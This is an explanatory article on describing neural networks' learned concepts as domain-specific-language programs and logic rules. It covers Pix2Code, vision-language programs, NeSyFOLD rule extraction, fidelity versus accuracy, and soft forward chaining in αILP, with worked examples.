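# Describing the concepts of neural networks in domain-specific languages and logic programs

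## What does it mean to describe a network's concepts in a formal language?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. An image classifier computes activations from pixel values, layer by layer, until the last layer yields a label such as "bathroom". The activations are only numbers, so anyone who wants to know what the network detects in an image has to supply a description. The usual descriptions are imprecise: a heatmap over the image, the few images that activate a unit most strongly, or an English caption.

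A stricter option is a formal language, a notation with fixed rules for which expressions it allows and what each one means. A description in such a language states a concept, which here means a property, object type, relation or pattern that an input either has or lacks. The description may be a short program, a set of if-then rules, a Boolean formula (basic terms joined by "and", "or" and "not") or a structured text pattern. A machine can evaluate it on a new input and return true or false. The strictness also limits the description to the language's concept vocabulary, the basic concepts that somebody put into the language beforehand.

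### One concept in three notations

The English sentence "every object is a cube" is clear enough, but it doesn't specify whether it is true of an image with no objects. A program for the same concept has to define that case, and by the usual convention it returns true.

Before a program can test objects, something has to find them. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Pix2Code*, a system that learns visual concepts from example images, used an object extractor, a neural network that turns an image into a list of objects. For each object the list holds the four coordinates of a box around it and one entry per attribute, such as size, shape, colour and material. Everything downstream works on this list and never touches the pixels again. With its inner variables filled in, the program that the system found for the cube concept comes to this:

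    (λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index shape u) cube)) x))

The notation is lambda calculus, in which λ (x) introduces a function with the input x. The program takes the list x. The function `forall` applies a test to each object on the list and returns true only if all of them pass. The test takes one object u, looks up its shape with `index`, and compares the result with `cube`. (The unshortened version keeps the attribute and the value as separate inputs, so the same inner function, given `color` and `cyan`, states that all objects are cyan.)

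Words like `forall` and `eq?` belong to a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language whose functions and operators suit one kind of task. Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that gives the right output on given examples, is easier in a small language because there are fewer programs to try.

The third notation is a logic program. Its building blocks are predicates, symbols that are true or false of one or more things, such as cube(o) or left_of(o, p). A logic program is a set of if-then rules over predicates from which a machine can derive conclusions. In the rules below, ":-" reads as "if" and a comma as "and":

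    all_cubes(X) :- image(X), not other_shape(X).
    other_shape(X) :- contains(X, O), not cube(O).

Rules of this kind have no word for "every", so they must express it indirectly. An image is all cubes if the program cannot derive that it contains an object of some other shape. This looks clumsier than `forall`, but a rule engine can return the chain of rules behind each conclusion, so a reader gets a reason for the particular case as well as the general statement.

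### Exceptions and negation as failure

The `not` in these rules is negation as failure, meaning that `not bed(X)` succeeds whenever the program fails to derive `bed(X)`. In ordinary logic, "not bed" instead asserts that there is no bed.

It suits rules of thumb. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, a method that derives rules from a trained image classifier, introduce it with the stock example: a bird flies, unless it is a penguin. Told only that something is a bird, the program concludes that it flies. Told in addition that it is a penguin, the program withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic never behaves this way, because there an extra fact can only add conclusions. "Bird" is the default part of the rule and "not penguin" the exception part. The same pattern covers rooms. Simplified a little, one of their illustrative rules makes a room with a tub a bathroom, unless it has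 a bed:

    target(X, 'bathroom') :- bathtub(X), not bed(X).

Suppose the first photograph yields only the fact `bathtub(img1)`. The program cannot derive `bed(img1)`, so it outputs "bathroom". A second photograph, of a hotel room with a tub beside the bed, yields both `bathtub(img2)` and `bed(img2)`, so the rule does not fire. A third photograph also contains a bed, but the network fails to detect it. The only fact is then `bathtub(img3)`, and the program outputs "bathroom" again, because the rule treats an undetected bed the same as an absent one. In NeSyFOLD, a predicate is true when the response of some part of the network exceeds a threshold, so `not bed` means only that the response did not exceed it.

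Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and a carelessly written set of rules could be circular. For example, the rule `p :- not p` would derive p exactly when it could not derive p. The NeSyFOLD rule sets avoid this by being stratified, which means that they contain no cycles through negation, as *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) explains. The paper calls such a rule set a stratified answer set program, after answer set programming, the dialect of logic programming it uses.

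### What the description is about

"Tub and not bed" could describe several different things, and whether it is correct depends on which.

A formal description could describe a concept that somebody has shown by example images. In the task set by Wüst and colleagues, a system is given positive and negative images and must find a program that is true of every positive and false of every negative. The program is judged against the concept the person had in mind, not against a network's inner workings, and the examples may fit more than one concept. In one task, the intended concept was an arbitrary object together with three other objects that are blue. The system returned a program for "more than two blue objects", which was the wrong concept but still classified all the test scenes correctly, because no negative image contained three blue objects and nothing else.

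Describing a network's concepts in a formal language could mean describing the behaviour of the whole network, that is, which label it gives to each input. A correct description must then reproduce the network's mistakes too. If the network labels every tiled kitchen a bathroom, the description must do the same. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports that methods for this task are customarily divided into pedagogical and decompositional algorithms. Pedagogical algorithms treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs, while decompositional ones extract rules from the individual units and then combine them.

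The description could also be of a single internal unit. In networks for images, the unit is often a kernel, a small filter that slides over the image and responds wherever its pattern occurs. NeSyFOLD turns each influential kernel of the last convolutional layer into a predicate. Kernel 52 starts out as `52(X)` and becomes `bathtub(X)` if it responds to bathtubs. Such a description is correct if the unit is active where the concept is present. A common score for this is intersection over union, the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. Many units are hard to describe briefly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, describes neurons that respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. Partly for this reason, work on language models often describes features instead, which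 are directions in the space of activations. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a few active components.

A description of a whole network can contain descriptions of its units. A NeSyFOLD rule set describes how the network classifies, and each predicate in it describes one kernel. If one kernel has the wrong name, the rules can mislead a reader even when they reproduce the network's labels perfectly.

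### Built in or extracted afterwards

Some systems use the symbolic description itself to compute their output. Pix2Code decides whether a new image shows a concept by running the program that describes the concept. *NeurASP* (2023), which joins neural networks to answer set programs, also trains a network through the rules. In one experiment, the training data are pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. A rule layer computes the probability of the observed sum from the network's current predictions for the two digits. The error signal passes back through that layer to the network, which learns to recognise single digits without labels for them.

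Post-hoc extraction derives a symbolic description of a network that has already been trained. This description can be wrong about how the network classifies. That error is impossible when the program itself does the classifying, at least for the steps after perception. In Pix2Code, the object extractor is still an ordinary neural network that no program describes.

NeSyFOLD extracts rules from a trained network, then uses them to replace all the layers after the last convolutional one, so the combined model classifies by rule. The rules describe the new model's last step exactly but only approximate the original network. On photographs of bathrooms and bedrooms, the original network was right 97 percent of the time and the model with rules 92 percent. Padalkar and Gupta train a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) to produce activations close to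 0 or 1, then likewise use their rules as the decision layer.

Such mixed designs are now the largest group. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and classed 45 percent as hybrids, 29 percent as extraction, and 26 percent as putting symbolic knowledge into training. Researchers define the field differently, however. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) counts a method as neurosymbolic only if symbols with well-defined meanings take part in learning or inference, which would exclude a rule list that only describes a trained network.

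Extraction is the older practice. Zhou traces it to a routine that Gallant published in 1988, and it became a research topic in the early 1990s. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, extracted rules from a network that detected wind shear with infrared sensors, and Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, did the same for problems from molecular biology. The basic method treats each unit as either on or off and looks for sets of incoming links whose weights are enough to switch it on, whatever the other links carry. The number of possible sets doubles with every link, so a unit with 20 links has more than a million. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, reduced the search by grouping links of similar weight, which gave rules of the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold, then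 A". But they relied on conditions that image networks don't meet. Their network for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) had 228 inputs, each of which stood for a particular nucleotide at a particular position. They had also built the hidden units from textbook rules, and assumed that training would leave the meanings of those units largely intact. A network that reads colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. A reader would learn almost nothing from a rule over single pixels, and the hidden units start with no meanings to preserve. Later methods for images therefore tend to write their rules over the last layers, where a unit may stand for something like a bathtub.

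### Accuracy, fidelity, grounding and comprehensibility

The older literature also left behind two measures that are easy to confuse. Let f_R(x) be the label that the rules give to an input x, f_N(x) the label that the network gives, and h(x) the correct one. In Zhou's definitions, with Pr for the probability over test inputs,

    accuracy = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]
    fidelity = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

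Accuracy measures how well the rules match the truth, while fidelity measures how well they match the network. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the inputs on which the network applies it. Comprehensibility is how well a person can use the description to predict or reproduce the behaviour it describes.

An invented example with 100 photographs of bathrooms and bedrooms shows how these differ. The extracted rule is the one above, which answers "bathroom" if there is a tub and no bed, and "bedroom" otherwise. The network mislabels ten photographs and the rule mislabels ten different ones, so both are 90 percent accurate. Because there are only two labels, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. This happens on 20 photographs, so fidelity is 80 percent. The rule classifies the photographs as accurately as the network does, but it fails to match the network's output on one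 photograph in five, including all ten that the network mislabels.

Rules can agree with a network on most examples but disagree on most of those it gets wrong. For the task of finding splice junctions in DNA (the boundaries between the parts that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out), Towell and Shavlik's rules agreed with the network on 93 percent of the training examples overall, but on only 31 percent of those that the network got wrong. For promoters, they agreed on only 10 percent of the network's errors. Zhou argues that some conflict between fidelity and accuracy is unavoidable, because when the network gets a test example wrong, the rules must either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He advises deciding what the rules are for, since somebody who wants an accurate and readable classifier can ignore fidelity, while somebody who wants to understand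 the network can ignore accuracy.

Now suppose that the kernel behind `bathtub(X)` really responds to white tiles, which in these photographs nearly always come with a tub. The name is misleading, yet neither measure registers it. Renaming a predicate throughout changes no output, so accuracy stays at 90 percent and fidelity at 80 whatever the kernel is called. Only a check of the grounding can help, which means looking at the inputs that make the symbol true. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) contains a simple instance. After training a network on three-by-three grids of X, O and blank cells, with handwritten digits in place of the marks, the researchers looked at which digits each of three output units responded to, and only then named the units X, O and B. (Where a system trains through its rules, a wrong grounding can even yield the right final answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.)

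Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four to measure, and the usual substitute is to count the rules and the conditions in each. This count can identify rule sets that are too long to follow. The basic search over sets of links, which Towell and Shavlik ran for comparison, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter network, and few people would read them. But the count doesn't measure whether people can use a rule to predict the output correctly. The bathroom rule scores about as well as a rule can, yet someone who had read it would predict "bathroom" for a photograph of a tub in a showroom with bare concrete walls and no bed. The rule answers "bedroom", because the kernel stays inactive when there are no tiles. Detecting such an error takes an experiment with people, and Stan and colleagues found few studies of this kind.

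## How does a system turn images into programs that state a concept?

To write a concept as a program, a system must find the objects in an image, have a language for statements about them, and choose one statement from an enormous number of possible ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), an early design, left most of that choice to a person by pairing each image with a question in English, so the system only had to translate the question into a program.

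### Programs translated from questions

The images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders that differ in colour, size and material. One of the questions asks for the colour of the cube to the right of the red matte object. Its program reads from the inside out:

    Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red Matte, Scene))))

`Scene` returns every object in the image, and the inner `Filter` keeps the red matte one. `Relate` returns the objects to the right of it, the outer `Filter` keeps the cube among them, and `Query` returns the cube's colour. The language has 13 such operations.

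They don't run on a tidy list of attributes like the one in Pix2Code. One network draws a box around each object, and another turns each box into a vector, a long list of numbers. For every attribute, the system learns a map from that vector into a separate space, in which each value of the attribute has a vector of its own. The probability that object o is a cube is then

    Pr(o is a cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(o), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

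ShapeOf(o) is the object's vector in the shape space and v_cube is the learned vector for "cube". The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The constant γ sets how much similarity is enough, τ sets how sharply the probability rises around that point, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that three objects have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05 of being red. `Exist` checks whether there is a red object by taking the largest probability, 0.95. `Count` estimates how many there are by adding the probabilities, which gives 1.9, close to the right answer of two. Every step is arithmetic on probabilities, so when the final answer is wrong, training can adjust the vector for "red" to bring the answer closer. This is how the system learned its concepts from questions and answers, without anybody labelling an object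 as red.

The part of the system that translates questions into programs learned by trial and error. It received a reward of 1 when its program gave the right answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong program can earn the reward by luck. For example, a program that looks left of the cube instead of left of the sphere may still find the same red object. Over many scenes, the wrong program will eventually give a wrong answer, and training will then favour it less. The order of training also mattered, because the perception part did no better than guessing when Mao and colleagues dropped the gradual increase in the number of objects per scene.

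With the full schedule, the system answered 98.9 percent of the CLEVR questions correctly after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set. A strong neural network without explicit programs reached 67.3 percent from a tenth of the images and needed all of them to reach 98.9 percent. But the system also relied on an object detector trained on 4,000 computer-generated images with a box for each object, and on hand-written rules that picked out the words in each question that named concepts. A larger limitation is that the program only restates the question, so someone who has images but no question can't use the system to find out what the images have in common.

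### Searching for the program

For each task, Pix2Code receives 25 images and no question. Five of the images show the concept and twenty do not, and Pix2Code searches for a program that separates the two groups.

Wüst and colleagues adapted its object extractor from a detector that writes out what it finds as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes words. For every attribute it writes a box and a label, and labels whose boxes nearly coincide go to the same object. The result for a CLEVR object is a list of eight whole numbers:

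    [x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max, size, color, shape, material]

The system could represent a large cyan metal cube as `[120, 80, 165, 125, 1, 7, 0, 1]`. Positions count from 0, so the colour is entry 5, and 7 stands for cyan.

The domain-specific language has 24 functions and constants, plus the digits 0 to 9. Each of these primitives has a type that fixes what may go in and what comes out:

    eq?      int → int → bool
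    index    int → list → element
    forall   (element → bool) → list → bool
    count    list → element → int

One function can take another's output as input only if the types match, so the search never applies "and" to a number and a list. But the types are coarse because all attribute values are integers. A program can therefore test whether an object's size equals its material, which is true of small rubber objects and large metal ones because their codes happen to match. The language permits many such expressions that no person would think of as a concept.

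The program for "all objects are small and there exists a purple object" comes to this, with its inner variables filled in:

    (λ (x) (and (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index size u) small)) x)
                (exists (λ (v) (eq? (index color v) purple)) x)))

The program takes a list of objects x and returns true if every object u on the list has the size "small" and at least one object v has the colour "purple". For a scene with a small purple sphere and a small gray cube, the `forall` part looks up the size of each object, finds the code for "small" both times and returns true. The `exists` part finds the code for "purple" on the sphere and also returns true, so `and` returns true. If the cube is large instead, `forall` returns false and so does the program, however many objects are purple.

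That program contains eleven primitives, not counting variables. Choosing each from 34 options gives about 7 × 10^16 combinations. The types rule out many of them, but a blind search still could not finish within the 12 minutes that the researchers allowed for a search during training. Pix2Code therefore uses a code model, a neural network that estimates from the object lists and the unfinished program how likely each primitive is to come next. The search extends only the most likely unfinished programs.

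The code model learns from solved tasks, but at the start there are none. Pix2Code therefore uses the form of wake-sleep learning used in DreamCoder, an earlier program-synthesis system. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the training tasks. In the sleep phase, the code model trains on the programs this search finds. A dreaming phase adds tasks for which the system generates both a program and the object lists, so each of these tasks has a known solution.

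Each round also adds to the library, the stock of primitives available to the search. When a piece of program keeps turning up in solutions, it becomes a primitive in its own right. In one trained library, three of the additions build on each other:

    f0 = (λ (x y) (forall (λ (z) (eq? y (index x z)))))
    f1 = (f0 5)
    f8 = (f1 6)

Here f0 states that all objects have value y for attribute x. Setting x to 5, the position of the colour entry, gives f1, which states that all objects have colour y. Setting y to 6, the code for purple, gives f8, which states that all objects are purple. The search now needs one correct choice to reach this concept instead of five. The system can also build longer concepts by combining library entries, such as "all purple and all spheres", which joins two entries with `and`.

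### How much of the result is due to the programs

Wüst and colleagues tested Pix2Code on two collections, each with training concepts and separate test concepts. RelKP contains drawings of flat coloured shapes with patterns such as two pairs of objects of the same shape. CURI contains CLEVR-style scenes. They compared Pix2Code with a neural network that learns to recognise new concepts without writing programs. The score averages the accuracy on positive images and the accuracy on negative ones, so guessing scores 50 percent.

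| Test set | Input to both systems | Neural network | Pix2Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelKP | images | 59.7 | 90.1 |
| RelKP | correct object lists | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| CURI | images | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| CURI | correct object lists | 73.7 | 74.2 |

Pix2Code sometimes runs out of time before finding a program, which happened for 7 percent of the RelKP concepts and 31 percent of the CURI concepts. Wüst and colleagues scored each of these concepts at 50 percent, as if the system had guessed. When Pix2Code found a program for a CURI concept, it scored about 82 percent on average, so these programs were still often wrong about new images.

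Pix2Code's 30-point lead over the neural network on RelKP disappears when both systems receive correct object lists, so most of it must come from perception. Pix2Code's extractor had trained on images with a label for every object, and its synthesis part had trained on correct object lists, while the neural network had to learn about objects from images sorted by concept. The table suggests that Pix2Code produced readable programs without losing accuracy. However, it took 13.5 hours to train on CURI, compared with 18 minutes for the neural network.

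There is better evidence for programs in a test with more objects. CURI scenes contain two to five objects, so Wüst and colleagues made new scenes with up to ten and gave both systems correct object lists during training. For "all objects are cubes", Pix2Code stayed at 100 percent with ten objects and the neural network fell to 56. The reason is plain from the program, since `forall` works the same way on a list of any length. For "all objects are metal and one is gray" the scores were 89 and 54, and Pix2Code lost points because one of its three runs had settled on a program that fitted the example images too closely. (Its results also vary with the type of concept, and counting gave it the most trouble.)

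The tests on photographs covered only seven concepts, and Pix2Code found programs for five. Four of these, such as "there is a dog or a cat", scored between 89 and 93 percent on new photographs, and "there are three persons" scored 68 percent. Pix2Code found no program for "there exist two dogs". The search assumes the object list is correct, so if the extractor misses a dog in an example photograph, the correct program appears to be wrong.

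### A vocabulary made for each task

An extractor for cubes and spheres does not work on photographs of birthday parties, and training a new one for each subject requires labelled images. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The system, Vision-Language Programs (VLP), needs no additional training.

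The system first shows the model all the images of a task and prompts it for words. For photographs of people handling things, it requests ten objects, five properties and ten actions. The paper calls this stage symbol grounding, although at this point the model only supplies a vocabulary. The system then uses the function `get_objects` to have the model identify which of the listed objects and properties a given image contains. For a birthday photograph, it might return `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`. A similar function covers actions. The system runs both functions on every example image in advance, so the search uses stored lists and does not call the model.

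The rest of the language consists of ordinary symbolic functions, such as `exists_object` and `exists_property`, and operators such as `and`, `or` and `not`. VLP arranges the whole language into a probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rules for building expressions, each with a probability. One rule lets a true-or-false expression (`bool`) take the form `and(bool, bool)`, another lets it take the form `exists_object(s, object)`, where s is the output of `get_objects`, and a third lets an object be `candles`. Starting from `bool` and applying rules until nothing remains to fill in produces a valid program. The program's probability is the product of the probabilities of all the rules used to build it, so longer programs tend to be less probable.

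Most rules have equal probabilities. The exception is the vocabulary, where a symbol e gets a weight that depends on how often it occurs in the example images:

    P(e) ∝ (n_pos / N_pos) × (n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg))

The symbol e occurs in n_pos of the N_pos positive images and in n_neg of the negative images. The formula multiplies the share of positive images that contain e by the share of positives among all images that contain e. A symbol that occurs in no positive image gets a weight of 0.01, so the search can still use it.

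For example, the concept might be a birthday cake together with candles, with six positive and six negative images. The weights below are based on invented counts, and the last column divides each weight by the total of 2.01.

| Symbol | Positive images | Negative images | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthday cake | 6 | 2 | 6/6 × 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.37 |
| candles | 6 | 3 | 6/6 × 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
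| person | 5 | 5 | 5/6 × 5/10 = 0.42 | 0.21 |
| balloon | 1 | 0 | 1/6 × 1/1 = 0.17 | 0.08 |
| bicycle | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The search has ten seconds to generate programs. VLP ranks them by their accuracy on the example images and uses their probability under the grammar only to break ties. The program "there is a birthday cake" classifies all six positives and four of the six negatives correctly, or 10 of the 12 images. If no negative image contains both a cake and candles, then "there is a birthday cake and there are candles" classifies all 12 correctly. If the grammar had just four equally likely rules for `bool`, this longer program would be about 48 times less probable than the shorter one, but it would still rank higher because it is more accurate. It would also rank above "there is a birthday cake and there are candles and there are candles", which is equally accurate but much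 less probable.

If the concept were "no bicycle", the formula would give the lowest weight to "bicycle", the one word the program needs, and the search might run out of time before trying it. In practice, the weighting seems to matter little. Compared with equal weights for all symbols, it changed the average score by between −0.9 and +1.1 points, depending on the vision-language model.

### Programs against direct prompting

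Wüst and colleagues tested VLP with five open vision-language models from 2025, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. For comparison, they showed each model the same examples, asked it to state the rule in English, and had it apply that rule to new images. VLP's average score across five benchmarks was higher with every model. The gain ranged from 5.5 points for Qwen3-VL (from 63.4 to 68.9 percent) to 13.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 (from 57.4 to 70.9 percent).

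These averages depend heavily on CLEVR-Hans3, a benchmark of synthetic scenes with rules such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere". The gains there are 16 to 40 points, but the test used only three of its concepts. Without CLEVR-Hans3, the average gain is still about 10 points for the small InternVL3, but only 2 to 3 points for the other four models. So the case for VLP is strong when the rule combines several attributes of many objects, but modest on ordinary photographs.

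Direct prompting beat VLP in five of the 25 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gap was for Kimi-VL on COCOLogic, a set of photographs with rules like "a dog or a car but not both", where direct prompting scored 77.9 percent and VLP 70.1. Kimi-VL returned a malformed object list for about 13 percent of those images, often because it repeated items without ever closing the list, which left the program with little usable input. Two of the other losses were on Bongard-OpenWorld, and the researchers attribute them to labelling errors in the benchmark. For example, the positive images for the concept "wooden floor living room" include a staircase. A vague English rule can still work despite such an error, but a search that rewards accuracy on the examples will favour a program that fits the error. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of mislabelled tasks, and nobody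 has shown that VLP would win on corrected labels.

To test whether the gains came from the search or just from having a list of objects, the researchers gave the models the same lists that the search uses and asked them to state the rule themselves. The models averaged between 56 and 62 percent, no better than with the raw images, while VLP scored between 66 and 71 percent. This is the best evidence in the paper that the search does something the models do badly on their own.

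The search also benefits from extra examples, because they rule out more wrong programs. For the concept "carry surfboard", one model's program after 20 examples was `(exists_action (get_actions IMG) holding)`, which would accept a photograph of somebody holding an umbrella. After 100 examples, the program required a surfboard. VLP's scores rose with more examples, while the scores for direct prompting stayed flat or fell.

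Wüst and colleagues also compared VLP with GPT-5. With high reasoning effort and no program, GPT-5 scored 78.5 percent on COCOLogic and 65.0 percent on CLEVR-Hans3. VLP scored 81.8 and 68.3 with a non-reasoning version of GPT-5 as its perception part, and used less than a sixth of the tokens. VLP with a GPT-5 that reasoned a little scored highest, at 84.3 and 70.0. But each figure comes from a single run, and the CLEVR-Hans3 test has 60 images, so a lead of 3.3 points there amounts to two images. On COCOLogic, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 81.8, while Qwen3-VL with VLP scored 78.8. VLP therefore seems closer to matching reasoning models in accuracy than to beating them, though it uses far fewer tokens. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year ago, so the result is weak evidence of how VLP would compare with newer models.

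### A rule behind the images

A VLP program states a rule that fits the images, but it doesn't explain how the vision-language model works. It calls `get_objects` without showing how the model decides that a photograph contains candles.

The program also doesn't describe how the model behaves when asked for the rule directly. In one task, the positive images showed round objects such as coins and wheels. Qwen3-VL, when asked directly, gave a rule about abundance and labelled both test images positive, although one was negative. VLP, using the same model for perception, found the program `(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)` and labelled both correctly. The program therefore doesn't predict Qwen3-VL's own answer for the negative image.

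The same goes for Pix2Code, whose programs describe neither the object extractor nor the code model that steers the search.

### Programs that draw the concept

The programs so far test whether an image fits a concept, but a program can also describe a concept by drawing instances of it. *Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie, 2024) presents a system that takes five examples of a concept and infers a template program, which is a drawing program with some parts left open. A hypothetical template for a cat's face might specify a round head and two mirrored ears in the same colour as the head, with a hole where the whiskers or a collar could go. Filling the hole and choosing the remaining sizes and colours gives a complete program that draws one cat, and different choices give different cats. One neural network proposes the template,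 and two more complete it separately for each of the five examples. The system prefers templates whose completed programs reproduce the examples closely while adding as little as possible to the template, because otherwise a template consisting of a single hole would fit everything.

The method needs no negative examples, and people can judge the description by looking at what it draws. Jones and colleagues tested it on arrangements of simple shapes, handwritten characters and 3D furniture. For the simple shapes, a classifier gave the new drawings an average probability of 91 percent of belonging to the intended concept, against 77 percent for the best neural alternative. In a study with 20 participants, people preferred its handwritten characters to those of a general-purpose neural generator 94 percent of the time, and to those of a system built specifically for handwriting 64 percent of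 the time. However, the specialised systems drew more varied characters. A template also shows which parts correspond across images, because the same line of the program draws the left ear of every cat. It does not directly answer whether a new image belongs to the concept. To find out, a user would have to complete the template to match the image as well as possible, then decide how close a match is close enough.

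## How are logical rules learned over a network's perceptions?

Pix2Code's search treats the object list as correct, so one undetected dog can make it reject the right program. Several other systems keep the network's uncertainty and use it when learning rules. If a detector gives a probability of 0.7 that object `o1` is a dog, these systems reason with the fact `dog(o1)` at a value of 0.7.

### Inductive logic programming

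These systems build on inductive logic programming, the task of finding rules that explain examples. The learner receives a set E⁺ of positive examples, a set E⁻ of negative examples, background knowledge B, and a language that fixes which predicates and constants the rules may contain. It must find a set of rules H such that

    H ∪ B ⊨ e    for every e in E⁺
    H ∪ B ⊭ e    for every e in E⁻

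The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Together with the background facts, the rules must let a machine derive every positive example and none of the negative ones.

Suppose that image 1 contains a red circle, image 2 a red square and image 3 a blue circle, and that only the first two are positive. The background knowledge lists the objects with their colours and shapes. A rule that makes an image positive if it contains a circle fails twice, since it misses image 2 and accepts image 3. This one succeeds:

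    positive(X) :- in(O, X), color(O, red).

So does a "program" that lists images 1 and 2 by name, but it would be useless for a fourth image. Learners exclude such answers with mode declarations, which state where a rule may contain a constant and where it must contain a variable. Logicians call a single rule a clause. The part before ":-" is the clause's head, and the part after it is the body. Replacing the variables in a clause with particular things produces a grounding of the clause.

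Classical rule learners require each fact to be true or false. Thresholding a detector's output produces such facts, but any threshold discards some correct detections and accepts some wrong ones. One wrong detection in a negative image is then enough to eliminate the right rule.

### Soft forward chaining

Ordinary forward chaining starts from the known facts, applies every clause whose body is true, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats. Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023), in *αILP*, replaced each of these steps with arithmetic on values between 0 and 1. Because a small change in a weight then causes a small change in the conclusion, gradient descent can train the rules. (Gradient descent adjusts weights repeatedly in whatever direction reduces the error.)

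An object detector first turns the image into one vector per object, containing the object's position and the probability of each colour and shape. A function attached to each predicate then computes a value for each fact. For `color(o3, red)`, the function returns the probability that `o3` is red. For `closeby(o1, o2)`, it applies a logistic regression to the distance between the two objects. Background facts get the value 1, and facts the system has yet to derive, including `positive(img)`, start at 0.

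To apply a clause, αILP goes through all its groundings and multiplies the values of the facts in each body. It combines the groundings with a soft version of "or":

    softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ))

When the constant γ is small, the result is close to the largest of the inputs. If a result exceeds 1, αILP scales the results down so that none does. It then multiplies the outcome by the clause's weight and uses soft "or" again to combine it with the conclusion's existing value. αILP repeats this procedure for a fixed number of rounds, so conclusions from one round can serve as facts in the next.

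### One inference, four answers

Take a clause for "same shape" with a weight of 1:

    same_shape(A, B) :- shape(A, S), shape(B, S).

The detector gives one object a probability of 0.9 of being a circle and the other a probability of 0.8. Each is otherwise a square. The clause has two groundings, one for each value of S:

    S = circle:   0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
    S = square:   0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

With γ = 0.01, the soft "or" returns 0.72. Another common way to combine groundings is noisy-or, which multiplies the chances that each grounding fails and subtracts the product from 1, giving 1 − 0.28 × 0.98 = 0.7256.

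If the two objects are independent, the exact probability that their shapes match is 0.74, which differs from both numbers above. It is the sum of the probability that both are circles, 0.72, and the probability that both are squares, 0.02. *NeurASP* calculates in this way. It multiplies the probabilities within each possible combination of network outputs, then adds the products for the combinations in which the query holds.

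Noisy-or falls short because it treats the groundings as independent. It subtracts 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.0144 for the case in which both hold at once, but two objects cannot both be circles and both be squares. The soft "or" falls short because it nearly ignores every grounding except the strongest. A fourth method, Gödel logic, takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", which gives 0.8. The differences grow when the detector is less certain:

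| Method | Circles at 0.9 and 0.8 | Circles at 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Product, then soft "or" (γ = 0.01) | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Product, then noisy-or | 0.7256 | 0.5359 |
| Exact, for independent objects | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Gödel logic | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the last column, a cut-off at 0.5 would make the soft "or" answer "different shapes" when the shapes more probably match.

Values like 0.72 are truth degrees, which depend on the evidence but also on details unrelated to it. With γ = 1, the soft "or" of the same two groundings is 1.12, which αILP has to scale down. Even with γ = 0.01, a second round of reasoning combines the old 0.72 with a new 0.72 and returns 0.727 without any new evidence. A degree of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that a conclusion will be right 72 times in 100. This may not matter for sorting images into two classes, as long as positive images get higher degrees than negative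 ones. The exact calculation, meanwhile, becomes computationally demanding, because even ten objects with three possible shapes each have 59,049 combinations.

### Learning which clauses to use

αILP finds its clauses in two stages. The first is a beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. It starts from a very general clause, such as "the image contains an object", and makes it more specific by adding a condition or by replacing a variable with a constant. The score of a candidate is the sum of its truth degrees over the positive images. In their experiments, Shindo and colleagues kept the best 20 at each step. Negative images play no part in this score, so an overly general clause can do well. The search therefore passes on all the clauses it selected along the way, both general and specific.

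In the second stage, the system chooses among the candidate clauses by giving each one a weight. A softmax function turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. A program with several clauses needs one such set of weights for each clause in the program. The system derives `positive(img)` for each training image, compares its degree with the correct label, and uses gradient descent to shift weight towards the clauses that reduce the error. Shindo and colleagues report that one clause usually ended with nearly all the weight, so they could read off the rule by taking the clause with the largest weight.

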